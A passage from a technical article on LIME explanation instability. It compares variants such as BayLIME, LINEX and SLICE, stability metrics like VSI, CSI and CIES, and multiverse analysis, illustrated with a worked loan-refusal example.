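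These scores show closer agreement with people, but a classifier can reach the right label for reasons people would not give. If the classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would include that word and score lower. The scores also do not measure whether repeated runs agree.

With LIME-LLM, the analyst also has to choose a language model, write its instructions, describe the dataset and decide how many replacements are meant to change the class. The method gives priority to replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so an earlier judgement about the answer influences the samples. Its kernel combines word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning, which requires another model.

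The choice of replacement words can determine the attribution. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "terrible" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" leaves the probability at 0.90, while replacing it with "great" lowers it to 0.10. The surrogate's input shows only that "terrible" is missing, not which word replaced it, so the attribution for "terrible" would be 0 if the replacement is always "awful", 0.80 if it is always "great", and 0.40 with an equal mix. The small number of samples is also a problem. For a review with 20 distinct words, the regression has to estimate 20 coefficients and an intercept from 20 samples, so the result depends partly on the regression penalty.

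### Changing the regression

BayLIME, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combines LIME's samples with a prior, which is an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand. For one feature, with equally weighted samples, the reported coefficient is

[λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · β̂

Here μ₀ is the prior value, β̂ is the estimate from n samples, and w is the weight of each sample. λ is the strength of the prior, and α is higher when the black-box outputs lie closer to a straight line. The two fractions add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of μ₀ and β̂.

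Suppose λ is 200 times α, a ratio that Zhao and colleagues used in some experiments, and there are 100 samples, each with a weight of 0.5. The prior then accounts for 80% of the result. If the prior value is 0.05 and two LIME runs give 0.24 and 0.32, BayLIME gives 0.088 and 0.104. The difference between the runs falls from 0.08 to 0.016, but only because both runs use the same prior value. The prior also makes the result less sensitive to the kernel width, for the same reason.

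Zhao and colleagues took priors for BayLIME from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method and from a tool that detects hidden triggers planted in image classifiers. Without a prior, BayLIME was no more repeatable than LIME. In the trigger test, they measured how much of the true trigger the explanation covered, with 1 meaning an exact match. BayLIME improved LIME's score from 0.385 to 0.406 on one classifier and from 0.599 to 0.637 on another. These gains are small, but they show that an imperfect prior can help, because the detection tool alone scored 0 and 0.150.

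A prior also gives an analyst direct control over the explanation. Someone who wanted time in the job to appear as the main reason could give it a high prior value and a large λ. Zhao and colleagues call choosing a prior to get a pleasing result "cheating", and acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) presents LINEX, which looks for coefficients that agree across several neighbourhoods. LINEX fits one linear model per neighbourhood, adjusting each in turn to fit what the others leave unexplained. It limits the size of each model's coefficients, and the explanation is the sum of the models.

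For two neighbourhoods with independent features and a loose enough sparsity limit, Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that LINEX reports zero for a feature if separate fits would give it opposite signs, and the smaller coefficient if the signs agree. When the signs differ, the two models' coefficients move in opposite directions until both reach the size limit and cancel out. In one example, separate fits gave coefficients of −0.033 and 0.084 for the first feature and 0.098 and 0.102 for the second. LINEX reported 0 and 0.093, whereas a single fit to the combined samples gave 0.029 and 0.095.

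For the curve x³ − 3x, kernel widths of 0.5 and 2 give slopes of −2.29 and +3, so LINEX would report zero. This avoids a misleading direction, but a reader might conclude that x has no effect. The conflict would not have appeared with the neighbourhoods used in most of the experiments, which were random resamples of one set of samples. At a width of 2, both resamples would give a slope of about +3.

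On a small dataset of iris flowers, LINEX reduced the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers from 0.319 to 0.044. Averaging LIME's explanations over the same resamples reduced it to 0.143, so averaging alone provided much of the gain. These figures compare explanations of different flowers and do not measure agreement between repeated runs. LINEX took about 2.5 times as long as LIME but made no extra calls to the black-box model.

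LINEX's conservative explanations can hide features that matter near a decision boundary. Dhurandhar and colleagues show six clothing images where blanking a competing method's top-ranked pixels changed the predicted class, but blanking LINEX's top-ranked pixels did not. They describe such cases as rare, and LINEX did better than the competing method on this test overall.

### Removing segments with uncertain signs

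SLICE, by Bora and colleagues, removes superpixels whose coefficients might be either positive or negative. It starts with one set of perturbed images and resamples it 10,000 times, fitting a surrogate each time. If the estimated probabilities allow either sign for a superpixel's coefficient, SLICE drops that superpixel from the explanation and leaves it unaltered in the next round. It repeats this until the remaining superpixels have consistent signs or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

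SLICE also blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out, using the blur strength that gives the highest adjusted R², a version of R² that penalises extra variables. Blurring alone made explanations almost as consistent as the full method did, and more consistent than removing superpixels alone did. SLICE took 89 seconds per image on one classifier and 45 on another, compared with 19 and 12 for LIME.

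A light blur leaves much of a superpixel visible, so the explanation may describe the effect of losing detail rather than hiding an object. Choosing the blur by R² may also favour small changes, just as choosing a kernel width by R² favours narrow kernels. A superpixel can also have an uncertain sign because its effect depends on another superpixel. If hiding it lowers the probability in half the samples and raises it equally in the other half, its coefficient will be near zero. SLICE would drop the superpixel even though it affects the prediction in every sample.

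### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Let t be the coefficient an explanation should report, and β the coefficient a method would give with unlimited samples. Two runs return β + e₁ and β + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are sampling noise. The difference between the runs is e₁ − e₂, so comparing them gives no information about how far β is from t. The average squared error includes both problems:

average squared error = (β − t)² + variance of the noise

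Suppose the correct coefficient in the BayLIME example is 0.28, and LIME's runs average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.04. BayLIME's runs would average 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.008. That standard deviation is a fifth of LIME's, but BayLIME's average squared error would be about 21 times LIME's (0.034 against 0.0016). With a prior of 0.28, BayLIME's runs would agree with each other just as closely, but its average squared error would be 1/25 of LIME's.

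DLIME has no noise, so any error comes from its choice of neighbourhood and surrogate. S-LIME and GLIME reduce the noise without changing β, so they keep any error in LIME's limit. One such error is the earlier attribution of +0.18 for being young, which came from impossible samples.

### How strong the evidence is

Knab and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that half of the methods had no available code and that many studies compared a new method only with the original LIME. Without code, other researchers must rebuild a method before testing it, and their version may differ from the original. Comparisons with LIME alone also do not show which of two new methods is better, especially when the studies measure different things.

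| Method | Compared with | Main evidence | Extra cost compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | LIME with 1,000 samples | same features in repeated runs | up to 10 or 100 times as many samples |
| GLIME | LIME and one variant | same superpixels in repeated runs, and fit | no extra calls |
| BayLIME | LIME and other explainers | same ranking in repeated runs, and fidelity | obtaining a prior |
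| SLICE | LIME and BayLIME | same signs and ranks in repeated runs, and fidelity | about four times the running time |
| LINEX | LIME and three variants | similar explanations for similar inputs, and fidelity | about 2.5 times the running time |
| Green LIME | LIME | error on a one-feature curve | calculating the design |
| ABLE | LIME and three variants | fidelity and stability | two adversarial attacks per nearby point |
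| LIME-LLM | LIME and other explainers | agreement with words people marked | generating text with a language model |

Several of these methods have not been compared with LIME given more computation. A new method that takes as much computation as ten ordinary LIME runs should do better than the average of those ten runs.

Bora and colleagues tested BayLIME against SLICE, giving BayLIME a prior from a method that uses the network's internals. In the removal and restoration test described earlier, BayLIME did worse than LIME in six of eight comparisons. In one of those six, its chance of failure was 53%, compared with 37% for LIME. The mismatch between blurred and blacked-out superpixels favours SLICE in this test, but it does not explain why BayLIME usually did worse than LIME.

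## Checks an analyst or auditor can run

The simplest way to check an explanation is to rerun the explainer on the same input and compare the results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores for this comparison. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether they give those features similar coefficients.

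### The two indices by hand

Suppose the bank has another model with more inputs. An analyst runs LIME three times on one applicant and requests three features each time. Every coefficient has a standard error of 0.02.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Time in the job | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Savings | 0.12 | – | 0.14 |
| Income | – | 0.13 | – |

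To compute the VSI, the analyst counts the features each pair of runs shares, divides each count by the length of the list, and averages the results. Runs 1 and 3 share all three features, and the other two pairs share two each, so the VSI is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3, or 78%.

To compute the CSI, the analyst puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient, here 0.039 on either side. A feature's score is the share of pairs of its coefficients whose intervals overlap, which here means coefficients no more than 0.078 apart. Debt ratio scores 2/3 because two of its coefficients, 0.27 and 0.36, are 0.09 apart, while time in the job and savings each score 1. Income appears in only one run, so it has no pairs and the published formula gives 0/0. The CSI is 89% if the analyst leaves income out and 67% if income counts as zero, so the analyst should state which rule they used.

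The VSI ignores the order of the features, and longer lists score higher by chance. Two lists of seven features picked at random from 20 would score 35% on average, and two lists of all 20 would always score 100%.

The CSI can be high even when the runs are noisy, because the intervals widen with the noise. If the standard errors are correct, the intervals from two runs fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whatever the noise level. With a standard error of 0.04, the intervals for the debt-ratio coefficients above would be twice as wide and would all overlap. A high CSI means that runs differ by no more than their standard errors predict, so the analyst still has to report how large those errors are.

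The CSI can detect a kernel that is too narrow, but this is partly because its formula for the standard error counts every sample, even those with almost no weight. If a tenth of the samples had a weight of 1 and the rest had a weight of 0, the formula would understate the standard error by a factor of about three, and the CSI would fall to roughly 62%.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a credit-risk model, using 56,311 loan records from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on one customer, with seven features per explanation. One group of settings gave consistent explanations, but another, with a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, gave a different regression line on every run. Each check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that neither index measures fidelity.

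### Whether two attributions overlap

An auditor may also want to know whether two features would keep their order in another run. Conti and colleagues estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions over many runs, then measure the distance between two distributions p and q:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

They call this attribution separability. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages that differ by Δ, it becomes

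d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), where z = Δ / 2σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If σ is 0.02, the distance between attributions that average 0.21 and 0.20 is 0.33, and the distance between attributions that average 0.30 and 0.20 is 0.99.

Conti and colleagues count two features as separated if d is at least 0.9. That requires a gap of about 2.7σ, at which independent noise would reverse the order in about 3% of runs. They then report k, the length of the longest list from the top of the ranking in which every feature is separated from the next.

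The eight coefficients in the earlier comparison of list lengths were 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.20, 0.12, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01. With σ at 0.02, k is 1, because the first gap is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.053. Taking four times as many samples would halve σ and raise k to 3. A version of the test for groups requires only that every feature on the list is separated from every feature off it. The top four pass this version even with σ at 0.02, so a reader could trust which features are on that list but not their order.

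Conti and colleagues compared explainers on data about customer churn, diabetes, heart disease and mobile-phone prices. When the black-box model was a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every churn and diabetes case, 74% of heart cases and 96% of phones. On the churn data, LIME's top six features formed a separated group for about 60% of customers, compared with about 30% for its top four, so a longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one.

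The measure can wrongly pass or fail a pair of features. Two features with the same average attribution can pass the threshold if one varies about twelve times as much as the other, even though neither is more important. A pair whose attributions rise and fall together can fail, even if their order never changes. The measure also doesn't test other widths or bins, because the explainer's settings stay fixed.

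### The CIES credibility index

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, make small changes to the input instead. They add random noise to each numerical feature, by default 3% of its value, and explain 20 altered copies. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) compares these with the original explanation:

CIES = max(0, 1 − average of Σ wⱼ · |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)| / Σ wⱼ · |φⱼ(x)|)

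Here φⱼ(x) is the attribution of feature j for the original input x, and x′ is an altered copy. The weight wⱼ is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's rank, and the weights add up to 1. A change in the top feature's attribution therefore counts twice as much as the same change in the second feature's.

Suppose debt ratio and time in the job have attributions of 0.28 and 0.18, and every altered copy gives 0.25 and 0.20. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the CIES is 1 − 0.027/0.247, or 0.89. The CIES can be high even when the main reason changes. If the attributions change from 0.21 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.21, time in the job replaces debt ratio as the main reason, but the CIES is 0.95.

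Văduva and colleagues tested the index on customer churn, German credit and employee departures, with four tree-based models and 100 cases per test. For models trained on the original data, average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 with SHAP and from 0.52 to 0.83 with LIME. LIME scored lower for every model on every dataset. Part of the difference is probably due to variation between random seeds, because their version of SHAP calculated exact values and LIME did not. Running the same test without adding noise to the input would measure this variation.

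Adding synthetic examples of the rarer outcome to the training data on employee departures produced the largest fall. One model's score with SHAP fell from 0.94 to 0.70, even though the model became better at predicting departures. The retrained model may respond more sharply to small changes, in which case its explanations should change too. Across cases, CIES also correlated with the stability of the predictions, at 0.72 for random forests and 0.33 to 0.44 for the other models.

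Văduva and colleagues argue that weighting by rank makes the index better at telling models apart. Their significance tests show only that the weighted and unweighted scores differ, which is a weaker result. On average, the four models came out in the same order under all five weightings they tried, including equal weights.

### What rank correlation and R² leave out

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. For the refused loan applicant, LIME's coefficients are 0.28 and 0.18 at the default width but about 0.007 and 0.005 at a width of 0.25, where the ridge penalty dominates. The order is the same, so the rank correlation for these two features is 1, although the coefficients have shrunk to about a fortieth of their size. If the analyst ranks features by absolute size, a change from +0.18 to −0.18 also leaves the correlation unchanged. Conversely, tiny changes among ten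 negligible, nearly tied features can lower the correlation considerably. An analyst should therefore report the largest change in any attribution, and any change of sign, alongside the correlation.

R² describes how well one surrogate fits its own samples, not how much the next surrogate will differ. For unweighted samples and independent columns, a binned coefficient has a standard error of roughly

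√[(1 − R²) · V / (n · q(1 − q))]

where V is the variance of the model's outputs, n is the number of samples and q is the share of samples in the applicant's bin. Suppose V is 0.04 and q is a quarter. An R² of 0.95 from 100 samples gives a standard error of 0.010, while an R² of 0.30 from 500,000 samples gives 0.0005. The surrogate with the worse fit is about 19 times more repeatable.

### Whether the listed features are enough

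*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" in another sense, to mean that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation selected. In the paper's example, an image classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from only the patches that LIME selected, but its answer changes to "coral reef" when three more patches of the same photograph are added.

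An explanation's stability rate is the share of possible ways to add features to it, up to a chosen number, that leave the prediction unchanged. The analyst estimates this rate by trying N random additions. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if N is at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), which is 738 for a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence. The test queries the black-box model but does not rerun the explainer, so it cannot detect variation caused by the explainer's random seed. An explanation can also pass easily if the model would make the same prediction for a blank image.

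### Running every defensible setting

A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible combinations of choices, so an auditor can see what another analyst's settings would have produced, which none of these scores shows. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommended it for machine learning in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, noting that even an analysis planned in advance gives the result of only one set of choices.

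Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove implausible combinations, and run the rest. They applied this to a study of friendships in primary-school classrooms, using 324 combinations. The finding that helpful children had more friendships held in all but five, but the finding that children with similar levels of helpfulness tended to be friends held in only 47. In the rest, the results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The second finding held in 41 of the 162 combinations that used the original study's measure of similarity, and in 6 of the 162 that used the alternative.

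The result depends on which settings the analyst includes. Linde and colleagues warn that including many poor settings can make a sound finding look fragile, and that including many near-identical ones can hide fragility. They also recommend separate analyses for choices that change the quantity being estimated. Changing the seed does not change that quantity, but changing the kernel width may. For the curve x³ − 3x, narrow and wide kernels gave slopes with opposite signs, so summarising the slope as "positive in half of the runs" would not describe either neighbourhood.

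*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends that causal researchers include only the causal assumptions that someone is prepared to defend, and report how much of the disagreement comes from them. Whether Shapley values should follow correlations between variables is a choice of this kind, and the two versions belong in separate tables.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied multiverse analysis to another type of explanation, circuits, which are the sets of internal connections that researchers identify as responsible for something a neural network does. Mahale varied seven choices in explaining how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs one language task. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim, and two of those claims chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common claim (41% of the total) placed the behaviour mainly in the model's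 early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers.

Mahale proposes a pass mark that requires the most common claim to have a share of at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance fixed in advance. The loosest tolerance in the study required a share of 80%. Using one evaluation metric throughout would have cut the disagreement by 14 percentage points, whereas using one seed would have cut it by less than 0.1 points. The combinations that produced no claim were concentrated in three of the four metrics, so a report should count failed runs. The results cover one model and one task, and they do not show how often surrogate explanations would fail.

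### A plan for one refused loan

Before running LIME on the refused applicant, the bank's analyst writes down two claims to test: that debt ratio and time in the job are the two largest reasons, and that debt ratio is the largest. The analyst plans to use 20 seeds, kernel widths of 1, 1.5 and 3, and three binnings. One binning splits debt ratio at the median because, in this example, the bank's risk reports do.

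This gives 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 explanations. With 5,000 samples each, they need 900,000 model queries, which take 15 minutes at one millisecond each. The analyst can avoid two-thirds of these queries by storing the model's outputs and reusing them for each width, because changing the width alters only the weights of the samples.

The bank's rule is known, so we can calculate what the runs would show. The coefficients below are averages over seeds and widths.

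| Bins | Debt ratio first | Debt ratio | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles for both | 60 of 60 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Deciles for both | 60 of 60 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Debt ratio split at the median, time in the job in quartiles | 0 of 60 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The bank could report that debt ratio and time in the job were the two largest reasons in all 180 explanations, and that debt ratio came first in the 120 that did not split it at the median.

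Debt ratio comes first in 120 of the 180 runs, but this does not mean it has a 67% chance of being the main reason. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) likewise does not treat the frequencies in a multiverse as probabilities, because nobody draws the settings at random. Here, the order depends only on the binning. Adding a fourth binning that split debt ratio at the 45th percentile would put time in the job first in all 60 new runs and lower debt ratio's share to 50%. The table is more informative than the share because it shows which choice changes the order.

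The 180 runs also cannot test what they have in common, including the model, the list of variables and the way LIME draws samples. In two further queries, lowering the applicant's debt ratio to 34% reduces the estimated risk from 0.70 to 0.35, and raising time in the job to 18 months reduces it to 0.45. Either change alone would reverse the refusal, which may matter more to the applicant than which reason comes first.

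### What to disclose, and when to decide it

Another analyst needs the following information to repeat the work and judge how much choice there was:

- the software version and every setting, including defaults, since these differ between packages and versions
- all the seeds, and the background rows if the explainer is KernelSHAP
- the definition of each explanatory variable, such as "debt ratio above 35%" instead of "debt ratio"
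- the model inputs that the explanation could not name, with the reason for excluding each one
- the number of explanations run, including trial runs and failures

The last item is the hardest to verify because published code does not show discarded attempts. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, so voluntary disclosure seems unreliable.

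Preregistration reduces this problem by making researchers publish their plan before they see results. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated record of deviations. Linde and colleagues prefer a registered report, in which independent experts review the plan first and can reject settings they consider unreasonable. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that exploratory work can be hard to plan in advance, and recommend keeping it clearly separate from the tests that follow.

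When a bank registers its plan matters as much as what the plan contains, because an analyst who already has the applicant's file can try hundreds of settings privately and register the most convenient ones. The bank could prevent this by filing one plan for all applicants before the applications arrive. An auditor could also choose the seeds afterwards, but this would change nothing in the loan example, where the order depends on the bins. Letting the auditor choose the bins and the list of variables would be more useful.

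### Matching checks to sources of variation

| Source of variation | Check that can detect it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | VSI, CSI and separability over repeated runs | every run may share the same error |
| Length of the list | separability of the features on and off the list | the gap may depend on the bins |
| Kernel width | multiverse analysis, with a separate result for each width | no width may suit the reader's question |
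| Bins, categories or segments | multiverse analysis | the plan may omit a binning that matters |
| Background data | multiverse analysis with several reference groups | the groups may answer different questions |
| Small changes in the input | CIES | the model's own behaviour may have changed |
| A variable left off the list | R² on samples that vary each column separately, and disclosure of exclusions | a correlated variable can hide the omission on real data |
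| Unrealistic samples | none of the checks that reuse the same sampling scheme | all the runs may agree on a misleading result |
| A variable that stands in for another, such as university for gender | none | the reader has to know what the variable represents |
| Choice of one model from several equally accurate ones | none that keeps the model fixed | the explanation may be correct for a model chosen to produce it |
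| Explanations that the analyst tried and dropped | none after the fact | a plan filed in advance helps only if the search had not already begun |
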